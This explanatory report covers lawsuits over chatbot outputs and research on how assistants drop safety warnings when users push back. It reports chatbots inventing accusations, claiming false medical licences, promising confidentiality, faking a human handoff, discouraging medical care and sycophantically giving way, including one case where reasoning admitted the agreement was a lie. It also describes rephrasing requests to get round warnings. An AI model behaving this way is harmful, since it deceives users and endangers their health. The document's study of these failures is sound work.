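Walters sued for defamation. After both sides had gathered evidence, Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court ruled for OpenAI on May 19, 2025. The law firm Haynes Boone explains that she gave three independent reasons for the ruling. OpenAI would therefore have won even if she had given the warnings no weight.

The first reason was that nobody in Riehl's position could reasonably have taken the summary as fact. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the main passages of the order. Cason relied on the "repeated disclaimers", on Riehl's experience of what he called "flat-out fictional" answers, and on the fact that the lawsuit was filed after ChatGPT's training data ended. She thought a reasonable user who knew all this would not have believed the output without trying to verify it. Riehl tried to verify it and knew within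 about 90 minutes that the accusation was invented.

The second reason was that Walters had not shown fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would produce false information. Cason answered that this would mean even a careful developer "could not operate a large language model like ChatGPT at all" without being liable for every error. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently. As a public figure, he also had to prove actual malice, the same knowledge or recklessness that Robert Starbuck must prove against Google. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had worked hard to reduce such errors, and Walters did not try to rebut this.

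The third reason was that Walters couldn't recover damages. He conceded that he hadn't suffered any harm and wasn't seeking compensation for actual losses. He also couldn't recover punitive damages, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction, which legally means a correction of the false statement.

Goldman thinks the case was too weak to teach much. But he points out that the judge gave OpenAI credit for its disclaimers, and that if such disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, lawsuits of this kind have no future.

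Cason did not have to decide whether ChatGPT's second answer had cancelled its first. OpenAI argued that no reasonable user could believe a summary from a model without internet access, but the second answer had contradicted that limitation. A reader who knew nothing else might have believed that ChatGPT had now opened the file. The contradiction made little difference in Riehl's case because he had a copy of the real complaint.

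OpenAI also emphasized that Riehl and Walters had each typed the same messages into ChatGPT the next day without getting the same mistake. Two attempts are weak evidence that the error was a fluke. If ChatGPT invented an embezzlement case in one of every five such conversations, two attempts would still miss it 64% of the time. The test was also too narrow for studying retractions, because a made-up summary about someone else would have been the same failure.

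### Why the result may be different when someone is hurt

Defamation law protects a person's reputation, which an accusation doesn't damage if its only reader doesn't believe it. In an injury case, the reader is the person who was hurt, and someone who stops taking a blood thinner because a chatbot reassured them has usually shown that they believed it.

Riehl was also unusually well placed to spot the error. He had read a press release about the lawsuit, had the complaint, and could call the head of the foundation, who told him the story was "completely made up". A patient has no such document to compare with a medical answer. The obvious way to check is to call the doctor, but in the blood thinner example the second reply made that call seem unnecessary.

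Even Riehl seems to have been unsure whether the claim was false. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that he had at one point suspected ChatGPT was describing another lawsuit against Walters, based on files that weren't public, but it argued that no reasonable user could have understood the output that way. Riehl searched online for accusations against his friend and looked up the case number ChatGPT had given him. He was an experienced user who knew the facts and had received several warnings, yet he did not dismiss the claim at once, which suggests that a general notice would be less effective for someone who knew less.

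Defamation and product liability law have different requirements for warnings. A notice may be enough to defeat a defamation claim if it makes readers doubt what they read about a person, and OpenAI's notice mentioned "people" first. In a product liability case, an adequate warning has to tell the user about the danger itself, which a general notice about mistakes does not do.

A patient also wouldn't have to prove actual malice, a requirement that protects debate about public figures. An ordinary injury claim can rest on negligence or a defective design. Cason's reasoning about negligence might still help a company, because an injured user can't win just by showing that chatbots sometimes make mistakes. But Walters lost that point for lack of evidence. If a user's expert could show that another version of the model kept the same caveat, the user would have something to compare OpenAI's conduct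 with.

Cason gave weight to testimony that OpenAI's efforts were "industry-leading". Goldman worries that OpenAI is so dominant that it largely sets the standard courts will judge it by. Chief Justice Maxey faced a similar argument in the cleaning fluid case, *Maize v. Atlantic Refining Co*, and refused to treat other manufacturers' labels as conclusive on what reasonable care required. A judge in an injury case could likewise refuse to treat other companies' chatbots as conclusive.

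The ruling would help a company most against a claim for negligent misrepresentation, where the user has to show that relying on the reply was reasonable. OpenAI could argue that anyone who had read its notices should have checked the reply. It could also argue that a user who knew from experience that ChatGPT invents things shares the blame. But the ruling comes from a county trial court, so judges elsewhere are free to disagree. The Munich court that held Google liable for false AI summaries found that a disclaimer wasn't enough.

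### The pastor's suit

Unlike Walters, Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, suffered a serious injury that he blames on believing the chatbot. He sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on July 22, 2026. His lawyers allege in Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care* that ChatGPT-4o gave him inaccurate medical advice for months and coached him away from the hospital while he was developing blood clots in both lungs, which nearly killed him.

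According to Quartz (2026), Winters had asked ChatGPT about dizziness and unstable blood pressure. He alleges that it repeatedly dismissed his concerns and told him to stay home and rest in a recliner. It allegedly said he would need professional attention only after another eight to ten episodes.

OpenAI responded by restating its notices. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should rely on it instead of getting medical care, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026). If the allegations are true, ChatGPT contradicted this position by telling a user how many more episodes to wait before seeing a doctor. A notice not to use ChatGPT in place of a doctor is of little help to someone receiving that advice.

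In Quartz's account, however, ChatGPT allegedly set a much too high threshold for seeking care. Quartz does not describe it telling Winters to see a doctor and then changing its answer when he objected. On those facts, his claim is more like *Maize*, in which the warning may have been too weak from the start, than *Stevens v. Parke, Davis & Co.*, in which promotion may have undone a better warning. To argue that ChatGPT cancelled its own warning, Winters would need to find a message in the months of conversation that told him to get help, and a later one that took that advice back.

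Winters may not need that argument. One of his theories is that ChatGPT practiced medicine without a license. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* describes this as a claim of negligence per se, under which breaking a law meant to protect the public can count as negligence in itself. Winters could then rely on the content of the advice even if an earlier warning was adequate. OpenAI would probably reply that general information about symptoms isn't medical practice, and that Winters shares the blame because he kept consulting a chatbot for months after the company told him not to treat it as a doctor.

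### Drug advice and a false handoff

In a related suit over a fatal overdose, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT-4o regularly helped a user named Sam choose drugs and made personalized suggestions, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. Their claims include defective design and failure to warn. They also say that such advice "ran contrary to OpenAI's own safety metrics", so the parties may end up arguing about the company's safety standards.

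If they can prove this, it would fill part of the gap that Cason found in Walters's case, which had no evidence of what a careful company would have done. A company's internal tests can show what it thought its model should do, how often the model failed, and that the company knew about the problem. But a standard that OpenAI set for itself is not automatically the legal standard, and a company that tests ambitiously shouldn't be worse off in court than one that doesn't test at all.

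A San Francisco court is now handling Winters's case together with a group of other suits. A February 2026 order in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) listed five earlier suits in the group, including *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, which followed a suicide. In the disputed reply in that case, ChatGPT allegedly told a user in crisis that a human was taking over the conversation when nobody was.

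A false handoff doesn't withdraw a caveat either, but it may be worse. The chatbot tells the user that the help a good caveat would recommend has already arrived, so the user has less reason to call a friend or a crisis line. A general notice that the AI may get facts wrong doesn't address this danger, because a person who had read it would not conclude that a promised human doesn't exist. The family would have to prove separately that the handoff contributed to the death.

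Another suit against OpenAI, from October 2026, concerns a user's epilepsy.

### Therapists who claimed to be licensed

Users of companion and role-play chatbots face a different contradiction, in which the chatbot's messages conflict with what the company has said about the product rather than with the chatbot's own caveat. In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and 21 other groups asked state attorneys general, professional licensing boards and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate two companies over this. Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025) is a request for enforcement rather than a lawsuit, so it contains no court findings.

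The groups tested therapist characters on Character.AI and on Meta's AI Studio, which lets people create characters and chat with them through Instagram. Character.AI's most popular therapist had more than 46 million interactions. Character.AI opened the chat with a notice that this was "not a real person or licensed professional" and that nothing in the conversation was a substitute for professional advice. Meta's weaker notice said only that AI generated the messages and that some might be inaccurate or inappropriate. The groups said both notices disappeared after the first few messages.

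The characters then contradicted the warning. The Character.AI therapist claimed to have worked in therapy since 1999 and to hold two professional credentials. When the testers asked for a license number, it replied that its code of ethics prevented it from giving one. The Meta character listed license details for Washington, DC, New York and Maryland, followed by 33 other jurisdictions. It also offered a "secure link" for verification, but the linked page did not exist.

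These testers were checking whether they could trust the character, as a careful user would, rather than pushing back against a warning. Companies often tell people to verify what a chatbot writes, but a user who asks the chatbot itself may get a false credential instead of a correction. By then, the notice contradicting that credential might have scrolled off the screen.

The companies could argue that the users who create the characters are responsible for what the characters claim. To try to answer this, the groups built their own trauma therapist character and stated in its description that it was unlicensed. The character still claimed a North Carolina license and gave a number, which the testers could not find in the state board's records. This is good evidence that the model can invent a credential that the creator has ruled out. But the tester's first message said they were "glad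 to see you are a licensed therapist", so the character may have been going along with a false premise. The Hamm judges who ruled against Aesthetify did not decide what should happen when a slanted question leads to a false answer.

However, a company can hardly treat such questions as unusual. People looking for a therapist naturally ask about credentials, and may well assume that a character called "licensed CBT therapist" has them. The groups also reported that ChatGPT did not claim a psychiatric license or promise confidentiality in their own test. That single comparison suggests that a chatbot can answer truthfully, though ChatGPT wasn't playing a therapist created by another user.

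### Promises of confidentiality

Both characters also promised to keep what users told them private. Meta's character said everything was "completely confidential" and protected by HIPAA, the federal medical privacy law. Character.AI's made an exception only for subpoenas and other legal demands, much as a human therapist might. But according to the groups, both companies' privacy policies let them use conversations for purposes such as product development and marketing.

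This contradiction is in some ways clearer than the one about licenses. A false claim to be licensed mainly hurts users who follow bad advice, while a false promise of confidentiality can mislead users into disclosing something they would otherwise have kept to themselves, even if the advice they get is excellent. The company also can't blame the mistake on the difficulty of medicine, because it wrote the privacy policy and knows what it does with the data.

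In their terms, Meta told users not to ask its AIs for medical or other professional advice, and Character.AI prohibited content that seeks to provide it. The groups allege that both companies promoted popular therapist characters anyway.

For up to 18 days after the testers stopped chatting, Character.AI emailed them about ten different therapist characters. The emails had a subject line about a new message from a therapy bot and a preview of some of its text, but they left out the notice about not being a licensed professional. They are much closer to ordinary advertising than chat replies are, since the company sent them unprompted to bring people back. They resemble the reminder advertisements for Chloromycetin, though an injured user would still have to show that the emails had made a difference.

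### Kentucky's case about children

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies and its two founders in January 2026. *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026) alleges that the company marketed Character.AI as harmless entertainment and promised that children's safety was a top priority, while its characters exposed children to sexual conversations and encouragement of self-harm. Some characters calling themselves psychologists, therapists or doctors allegedly gave mental health advice to minors. The state accuses the company of deceiving consumers and failing to warn users and parents.

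Kentucky mainly describes a contradiction between what the company told the public and how the product behaved. This is closer to ordinary overpromotion than to a retraction, because parents who believed the company's assurances would have had less reason to look for warnings or supervise the app. Kentucky also avoids the argument over whether a chatbot's replies count as promotion, since the company made the assurances itself.

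One of Kentucky's examples is less convincing. The state quotes the company as promising in its marketing that "Characters are good at pretending to be real". But according to the state's own footnote, the line comes from a help page for users who suspected that a real person had joined the chat, so it was probably meant to explain that the character was only pretending. The page could still help Kentucky by showing that the company knew some users were confused, and so had reason to doubt that its standing notices were working.

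Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would remove open-ended chats for users under 18. Kentucky says children can get around this by entering a false birth date, and that they can still use other features. The change doesn't undo any earlier deception, but because it came before the lawsuit, the state will have to show that the danger continues if it wants a court to order further changes.

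### Pennsylvania's case about a fake psychiatrist

Pennsylvania took a narrower approach. On May 1, 2026, its Department of State and Board of Medicine asked the state's Commonwealth Court to stop Character Technologies from practicing medicine without a license. Their *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) is based on one investigator's conversation with a character called Emilie, whose profile read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." By mid-April, users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times.

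The investigator told Emilie that he felt sad, empty and tired. She mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether she could assess if medication might help, she replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". She claimed to have studied at Imperial College London and to be registered in the United Kingdom. He then asked whether she was licensed in Pennsylvania. She said yes and gave a number that was not a valid Pennsylvania medical license.

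Unlike Walters, the state doesn't have to show that anyone was injured under the Pennsylvania law. Riehl's disbelief ended Walters's defamation case, but the state's case doesn't depend on whether its investigator, who was looking for unlicensed practice, believed that Emilie was a doctor, and presumably the investigator never did. Governor Josh Shapiro's administration isn't asking for compensation. It is seeking a preliminary injunction, a court order that would stop the conduct while the case continues.

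Character Technologies responded that its characters are fictional and that users create them, according to Particle News. This is a serious defense, because an actor who plays a surgeon isn't practicing medicine. A user who picks a character described as a psychiatrist, and is cast as the patient, may likewise only want to act out a scene. If the notice makes clear that everything in the chat is fiction, Emilie's license number could be part of the story.

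But a television doctor can't tell viewers that she is licensed in their state and offer to assess them for medication. The investigator asked a factual question that mattered outside any story. A user who was really depressed might have asked it in the same words, and the platform had no reliable way to tell the two apart. A character could stay in the story for most of the conversation but step out when someone asks whether she is really a doctor, with little harm to the fiction.

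Other companies' chatbots have the same problem. White (2026) reported in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose* that characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI gave false Pennsylvania license numbers when a reporter asked. The reporter had chosen doctor characters or created them with written descriptions, so the test doesn't show how often an ordinary companion would claim to be a doctor. It does suggest that these products often stay in character when a truthful answer would break the role.

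The case may depend on whether a notice can make a false claim to hold a license legally harmless. Pennsylvania's strongest argument is that licensing laws exist so that people don't have to work out for themselves who is really a doctor. Duane Morris' *No AI Law, No Problem* noted in May 2026 that no court had yet ruled on the allegations or found the company liable.

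## How often do assistants withdraw a warning when users object?

Assistants often back down when users object, but no study appears to measure how often they withdraw a warning they should have kept. The closest evidence comes from scripted medical conversations, mostly with downloadable models rather than the leading commercial ones. In about six of every seven conversations that began safely, the model endorsed something dangerous after four or fewer objections. Commercial models vary widely. In a similar test of eight models, between 24% and 96% of the conversations that began safely led to unsafe advice within two more messages, depending on the model.

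Measuring how often assistants withdraw warnings when users object could also help a court tell whether a dropped warning was a fluke. The two repeat attempts in the *Walters* case could not show this.

### What would have to be measured

The retention rate is the share of conversations in which the assistant still maintains a sound warning after a given number of objections. To measure it, a researcher would count only conversations in which the assistant's first answer includes a sound warning, such as not to stop taking apixaban without calling the doctor. The user would then object without offering relevant new information, and the researcher would check after each reply whether the assistant still maintained the warning.

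An assistant that never changed its advice would have a retention rate of 100%, even if some of its warnings should have changed. The researcher would therefore also need to include conversations in which the user has a good reason to object, such as the surgeon's instruction in the earlier example, and record how often the assistant correctly changes its warning.

Even a low withdrawal rate adds up over a long conversation. If an assistant withdraws 5% of its remaining warnings each time the user objects, about 60% (0.95^10) remain after ten objections. If it withdraws 10% each time, about 35% remain. A test with a single objection would score these two assistants 95% and 90%, understating how much they differ over a longer conversation.

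The arithmetic assumes that every warning is equally fragile, but an assistant may keep some warnings however often the user objects and withdraw others easily. If it never withdrew half of its warnings and had a 10% chance of withdrawing each of the others at every pushback, the first pushback would still remove 5% overall. But about 67% would survive ten pushbacks, because fewer fragile warnings would remain each time. Researchers therefore can't work out the result of a long argument from a short one and have to test the long one directly.

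Researchers have to decide how to count a warning that an assistant drops after one objection and repeats after the next. It seems best to count the warning as withdrawn, since a user who has just read the reassurance may close the chat and act on it.

### How many answers contain a warning at all

Medical disclaimers have almost disappeared from chatbots' answers. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), 26.3% of language models' answers to medical questions had a disclaimer in 2022, but only 0.97% did in 2025. For questions about medical images, such as mammograms and chest X-rays, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

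Advice to see a doctor is different from a disclaimer that the model isn't one, and the advice is still common. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) audited 35,055 answers to questions about mental health and found that 85% recommended consulting a professional, while 11% included a disclaimer that the model was not qualified to give medical recommendations. This is somewhat reassuring, because the apixaban user needs to know whom to call more than they need a reminder that they are talking to software.

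Twenty-one models included a disclaimer in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus included one in 91%. Models advised seeing a professional in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers, but in 66% of answers to clinicians asking about the same case. This difference is mostly sensible, since clinicians are already professionals. But an assistant usually can't check a user's job, so a patient who claims to be a nurse might get fewer warnings.

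Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *WILDSEEK*, collected 3,077 real questions that people had asked chatbots on subjects such as health, money and law, and evaluated answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Gemini model. A separate language model checked whether answers that gave guidance included suitable disclaimers and referrals to professionals. On average, 14.3% did not. The failure rate was 7.3% for factual questions and 21.3% for questions that called for analysis or advice, where a caveat often matters most. The grading model had caught only about three-quarters of the failures that people found in a sample, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

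The same work gives an average sycophancy rate of 8.6%, but this is weak evidence about warnings. The rate covers five patterns, including leaving out caveats, flattery and accepting dubious premises, and the paper does not publish separate rates for each. Its text and results table are also inconsistent on whether web search increases or reduces sycophancy.

All three studies graded assistants' answers to a question, not their replies to an objection. They give an idea of how many caveats assistants include before a user objects.

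### Patients who argue

*MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) comes closest to a retention test. It contains 600 health conversations built around unsafe beliefs, and a physician reviewed the correct advice for each one. The user asks a question and then pushes back four times, citing first their own experience, then their friends and family, then an article or video, and finally demanding that the model agree. The first objection is the same kind as "I've skipped doses before and was fine."

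Joy and Farhan ran these conversations on 20 models under four sets of instructions, for a total of 48,000 conversations. In reply to the opening question, the models agreed with the unsafe belief 5.9% of the time. After the user mentioned their own experience, that rate rose to 58.5%, and the share of clearly safe replies fell from 84.3% to 19.9%.

The table covers the 45,148 conversations in which the first reply was not unsafe. Its figures follow from Joy and Farhan's counts of when each conversation first became unsafe.

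| The user cites | Share of surviving conversations that fail here | Share with no unsafe reply so far |
|---|---|---|
| Their own experience | 57% | 43% |
| Friends and family | 17% | 36% |
| An article or video | 44% | 20% |
| Nothing new, but demands agreement | 31% | 14% |

This is equivalent to losing about 39% of the surviving conversations at each pushback, far more than the 5% in the earlier example. But the losses were very uneven, with more than half of the conversations failing at the first objection. Joy and Farhan think that models have often learned the safer advice but treat the user's earlier good luck as evidence against it. In the blood thinner example, such evidence should barely change anyone's mind.

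The grader checked whether replies agreed with a dangerous belief, not whether they lacked a caveat, so these figures are not quite retention rates. Many of the unsafe replies still mentioned the risk, or even recommended a doctor, and then explained how to go ahead. Counting them as unsafe seems right, because a reply like "Ask your doctor, but if you do stop, watch for these symptoms" includes the caveat but gives the user permission to ignore it.

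The table also overstates how often warnings survive, because it counts vague replies as cases where the warning held. After the user cited friends and family, 46.3% of replies neither agreed with the unsafe belief nor clearly rejected it. This group could include replies from an assistant that had stopped mentioning the doctor. Many models also wavered. In 18.3% of conversations, the model agreed after the first objection, backed away after the second, and agreed again after the third and fourth.

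When Joy and Farhan shuffled the order of the objections for six models, five did somewhat better. GPT-5.4-Mini, the most resistant of the 20 models, gave at least one unsafe reply in 50.3% of conversations with the original order and 42.3% with the shuffled one. At the other extreme, a small version of Google's Gemma failed in 99.9% of conversations.

None of the 600 users has a good reason for objecting, so the test can't show whether a model would accept one. Two of the four sets of instructions told the model to ignore the user's comments, opinions and corrections. Adding this to the plain instructions reduced the share of conversations with an unsafe reply from 92.9% to 77.8%, one of the test's more hopeful results. But a model that followed the instruction would also ignore a good reason for objecting, such as a surgeon's orders.

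### Patients who ask again in another way

Users can get past a warning without arguing against it. In *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) tested eight commercial and open models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 500 conversations about serious illness. The user might describe a dental abscess with a swollen face, say they plan to treat it themselves, and ask which medicine to take. They then rephrase the request in two follow-up messages, for example by asking what doctors normally prescribe.

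The first answer was safe in 2,915 of the 4,000 conversations. In 1,789 of those (61.4%), the model later gave medication guidance that the user could act on, such as confirming a drug or giving a dose. Grok 4.3 did this least often, at 24.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro most often, at 96.2%. Most failures again came early, with models giving such guidance in 54% of the initially safe conversations at the first follow-up and in 17% of the remaining ones at the second.

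Asking what other people take, or for general education, worked far better than asking how to get the medicine from a pharmacy. This user has already promised to take whatever the assistant names, so general information works as a prescription, even though a company could fairly object that the usual treatment for an abscess is in any textbook.

This failure differs from a retraction because the assistant may never take back its advice to see a doctor, and may even repeat it just before giving the dose. But the practical effect is similar, and a test that only checked whether the caveat was still there would miss the problem.

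Two physicians checked 400 of the conversations and found that the automated grader had slightly undercounted failures. Their labels gave a failure rate of 60.1%, compared with the grader's 54.7%.

### From one question to 24 objections

Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, had six models judge whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. When a follow-up message merely asked whether they were sure and told them to reconsider, each model changed between 4% and 11% of its answers. When the user claimed the answer was wrong, they changed 15.5% to 34%. Depending on the model, 13% to 27.5% of all answers went from right to wrong.

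"Scaffolding" here means the rounds of feedback and checking an AI agent goes through as it works. The experiment used ordinary follow-up messages, without the tools or planning that agents have. It is also a poor guide to safety warnings because it asked models to tell fake hotel reviews from real ones. People can barely do this, so a model has good reason to be unsure of its first guess. The apixaban label leaves much less room for doubt. The models tested, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old.

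The results also seem partly inconsistent. On average, 19.4% of answers went from right to wrong and 6.1% from wrong to right, which should have reduced accuracy by about 13 percentage points, but Jittham reports a drop of 6.3. This may be because the models gave different first answers in different parts of the experiment, but it would be unwise to rely on the exact figures.

Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, studied much longer arguments with newer models. They had a language model play a user who sincerely believed something false, such as that stoplights use weight sensors in the road to detect cars. The simulated user answered each reply with a new argument, for up to 25 turns. They tested 100 false beliefs and 100 questions that rested on a stereotype.

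Their grader recorded a collapse only when the assistant asserted the false belief as its own view, not when it apologized or stopped giving the correct answer. That is a reasonable way to avoid false alarms, but it would be the wrong test for whether an assistant has withdrawn a warning. For example, an assistant that stops mentioning the doctor has withdrawn its warning, even if it never says that stopping the tablets is safe.

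Tang and colleagues separately counted what they call soft caves, in which the assistant mostly sides with the user and the correct answer disappears from its reply. Adding the conversations that had a soft cave but no collapse to those that collapsed better shows how often a correct statement disappeared. The table shows the results for the 100 false beliefs.

| Model | Collapsed within 5 turns | Collapsed within 25 turns | Collapsed or had a soft cave |
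|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 100% |

A few of these collapses reflect ignorance, because the model never gave the right answer. GPT-5.6 Terra began with the correct answer in 98 of its conversations and kept it through all 24 pushbacks in 35. At a constant rate, that means about 4% of the remaining conversations collapsed at each pushback, close to the 5% in the earlier example. After nine pushbacks, 55 of the 98 conversations (56%) had not collapsed. The rate was about 6.5% per pushback at first and less than 4% later, as one would expect if some answers are easier to give up than others.

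All four models resisted stereotypes better than false facts. The share of conversations that collapsed within 25 turns ranged from 20% (GPT-5.6 Terra) to 62% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Tang and colleagues suggest that models resist stereotypes better because developers train them to reject stereotypes but not to defend ordinary facts against a stubborn user. Safety training might also help models maintain medical warnings, although the MedPRESS results show little sign of this in the models tested.

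Among models that show some of their reasoning, the correct position still appeared in that reasoning in 50% to 89% of the collapses that Tang and colleagues examined. In the stoplight conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out. A record like that would make it harder for a company to blame the mistake on the difficulty of the subject.

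Emotional appeals seemed to work best. The assistant's position weakened on 44% of turns in which the simulated user expressed feelings such as anger or hurt, compared with 22% of turns with plain disagreement. But the simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have used emotional appeals when the assistant's position was already weakening.

### Everyday pressure and the cost of standing firm

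*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) used conversations closer to ordinary life than a 24-message argument about stoplights. In each one, a simulated user sends five messages and reacts to what the assistant writes. The study tested eight models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

In one of their illustrations, a team lead wants to complain about a colleague who missed a deadline, and suspects it was deliberate. The assistant should answer that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent. That answer should stay the same if the team lead writes "I need you to take my side", but change if the team lead produces a verified message in which the colleague admits doing it on purpose. The same distinction separates a retraction from a justified update.

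Of the 500 scenarios, 390 test for sycophancy. Failure rates on these ranged from 26.2% (Grok 4.6) to 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash). The failures include unearned praise and one-sided use of evidence, so these rates overstate how often a model took something back. The rule against giving in to pressure without a new reason is more relevant. Models broke it in 33% of the scenarios on average, with a range of 14% to 46%. Of the failures the grader cited, 94% came after the first reply, so a test of first answers alone would have missed them.

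No model broke the rule that it should update its position when the evidence calls for it, but this is limited evidence that the models make justified updates. Only about 55 scenarios tested this rule. When Pulipaka and colleagues looked closely at these scenarios with another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, they found many in which its first answer was already correct and the user's evidence gave it no reason to change, so a model could pass them without updating anything.

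The other 110 scenarios test whether an assistant acknowledges what users have shared about their feelings and circumstances, describes it accurately and respects their choices. Pulipaka and colleagues included them because a model that stops flattering people can become cold. With ordinary instructions, seven of the eight models failed no more than 5.5% of these scenarios, but Grok 4.6, the least sycophantic model, failed 26.4%.

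Then they gave the models stricter instructions to put accuracy first. Sycophancy fell sharply for every model, from 27.4% to 3.1% for GPT-6-Astra and from 64.4% to 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. On average, models broke the rule about pressure in only 5% of scenarios. But all eight models' replies became colder. The rate of failing to acknowledge the user rose from 0.9% to 15.5% for GPT-6-Astra and from 5.5% to 41.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. About half of these failures were severe.

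A cold reply to the apixaban user might repeat the advice to call the doctor but never mention the bruising that prompted the question. This poor answer would pass a test that measures only whether the assistant kept its warning.

A third set of instructions suggests that the trade-off is partly avoidable. Pulipaka and colleagues told four of the models to hold their position under pressure but also to be warm and recognize what the user had disclosed. Sycophancy fell to 8.2% for GPT-6-Astra and 24.9% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and no model failed more than 2 of the 110 scenarios about acknowledging the user. The strict instructions still produced the least sycophancy. The researchers also wrote the third set with their own scoring rules in mind, so the result may not carry over to conversations outside their test.

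### Simulated users and automated graders

These failure rates come from conversations that researchers designed to be difficult, so they don't estimate how often real assistants fail real users. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two versions of every scenario, and when only one version made a particular DeepSeek model fail, they kept that version. Joy and Farhan gave every user an unsafe belief and had them push it four times, whatever the model replied.

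An assistant's retention rate also depends on the simulated user. In Tang and colleagues' tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an adaptive user caused a collapse within five turns in 50% of conversations, compared with 20% for a fixed script. Using a weaker model to play the user reduced the collapse rate after 25 turns from 92% to 75%. A company could therefore make its product look better by testing it with a simulated user who is easily satisfied.

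It would help to know how often real people push back, and how many times. If most patients object only once, the most relevant figure is the loss after the first objection, which ranges from about 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra on trivia to 57% for the models in MedPRESS. The long tests matter more for people who talk to a chatbot about the same illness for months, as Scott Winters says he did.

Automated graders are a further source of error. Pulipaka and colleagues repeated an older test in which a model answers questions about mathematics and medicine and then faces a rebuttal. GPT-4o graded 93 of the 400 conversations as sycophantic, while Gemini 3.8 Flash graded 40 of them that way from the same replies. In nine of those 40, the model had been wrong and had properly corrected itself, but the older test counts any change between right and wrong as sycophancy. That rule would be a serious flaw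 in a study of warnings, because patients sometimes need the model to change its answer.

Most of the graders agreed fairly well with people. Tang and colleagues' grader, for example, matched a human annotator on 88% of 100 replies, though the same model, Claude Sonnet 5, also played the user and was one of the assistants tested. But small grading errors compound, as small losses do. If a grader wrongly marked 2% of intact caveats as withdrawn after each reply, an assistant that never withdrew any would appear to lose about 18% of them over ten pushbacks. People would need to check the replies where the grader first marked a caveat as withdrawn.

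A direct test of retention could reuse much of this work. MedPRESS has suitable conversations, Tang and colleagues' grader already records whether a correction is still in the reply, and the FIGS scenarios offer examples of how to write a user who has good evidence. Four hundred separate conversations should be enough to distinguish an assistant that loses 5% of its caveats at each pushback from one that loses 10%, because a measured retention rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points.

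## Do users act on the warning or on the reassurance?

No experiment appears to have tested what people do after a chatbot gives a sound warning and then withdraws it. Related experiments suggest that people often act on the reassurance. Many people follow bad advice even when it comes with a disclaimer, and people who talk to an agreeable chatbot end up more confident than people who talk to one that disagrees. But one large study found that ordinary chatbots, although they tend to side with the user, still move people away from their first inclination on average.

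The answer matters because the apixaban user can't prove causation if they would have stopped the tablets anyway.

### Disclaimers on AI answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that a fixed disclaimer can help. Its 400 American participants had to answer two hard logic questions from the law school entrance exam and count the contents of jars in two photographs. They answered on their own, saw advice from GPT-4o that was randomly good or bad, and answered again. For one group, each piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it.

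On the logic questions, people whose own answer conflicted with bad advice followed that advice 56% of the time without the disclaimer and 44% with it. This improvement was barely statistically significant. People followed good advice about as often with the disclaimer as without it, so it didn't make them distrust all advice. On the counting task, the disclaimer did not reliably help people tell good advice from bad.

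The test conditions were also favorable to the reminder. Participants saw only four pieces of advice, each with the reminder directly below it, while a regular user may have had "AI can make mistakes" on screen for a year. Bo and colleagues expect people to start ignoring a fixed disclaimer over time.

A much smaller survey shows why it's risky to ask people whether a disclaimer affected them. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, had 52 people rate short paragraphs of advice, some with a disclaimer and some without. On a five-point scale, they rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.40 when it was in bold type and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. The doctors in the drug cases may have been no better at judging what had influenced them.

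Some of Todkar's participants took the disclaimer as a sign that the AI was honest about its limits, and trusted it more. *Scary Health Warnings Can Boost Sales*, by Carmon, Steinhart and Trope, reports that a warning can also make an ordinary product more appealing if time passes before the decision, because people remember that the seller seemed honest and forget the details of the danger. If chatbots work the same way, a notice that the user accepted at sign-up may improve the company's reputation more than it increases the user's caution. This may not apply to the caveat about apixaban, which the user would have just read.

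People's messages after a warning can also be misleading evidence of whether it worked. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a participant who asked for an exact day-by-day trading plan after receiving live warnings that a chatbot was giving unverified stock tips and personalized investment advice. A lawyer who read only the transcript would probably conclude that the warning had failed, but the participant told the researchers that it was helpful and said they would consult a professional before acting.

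### Wrong medical advice

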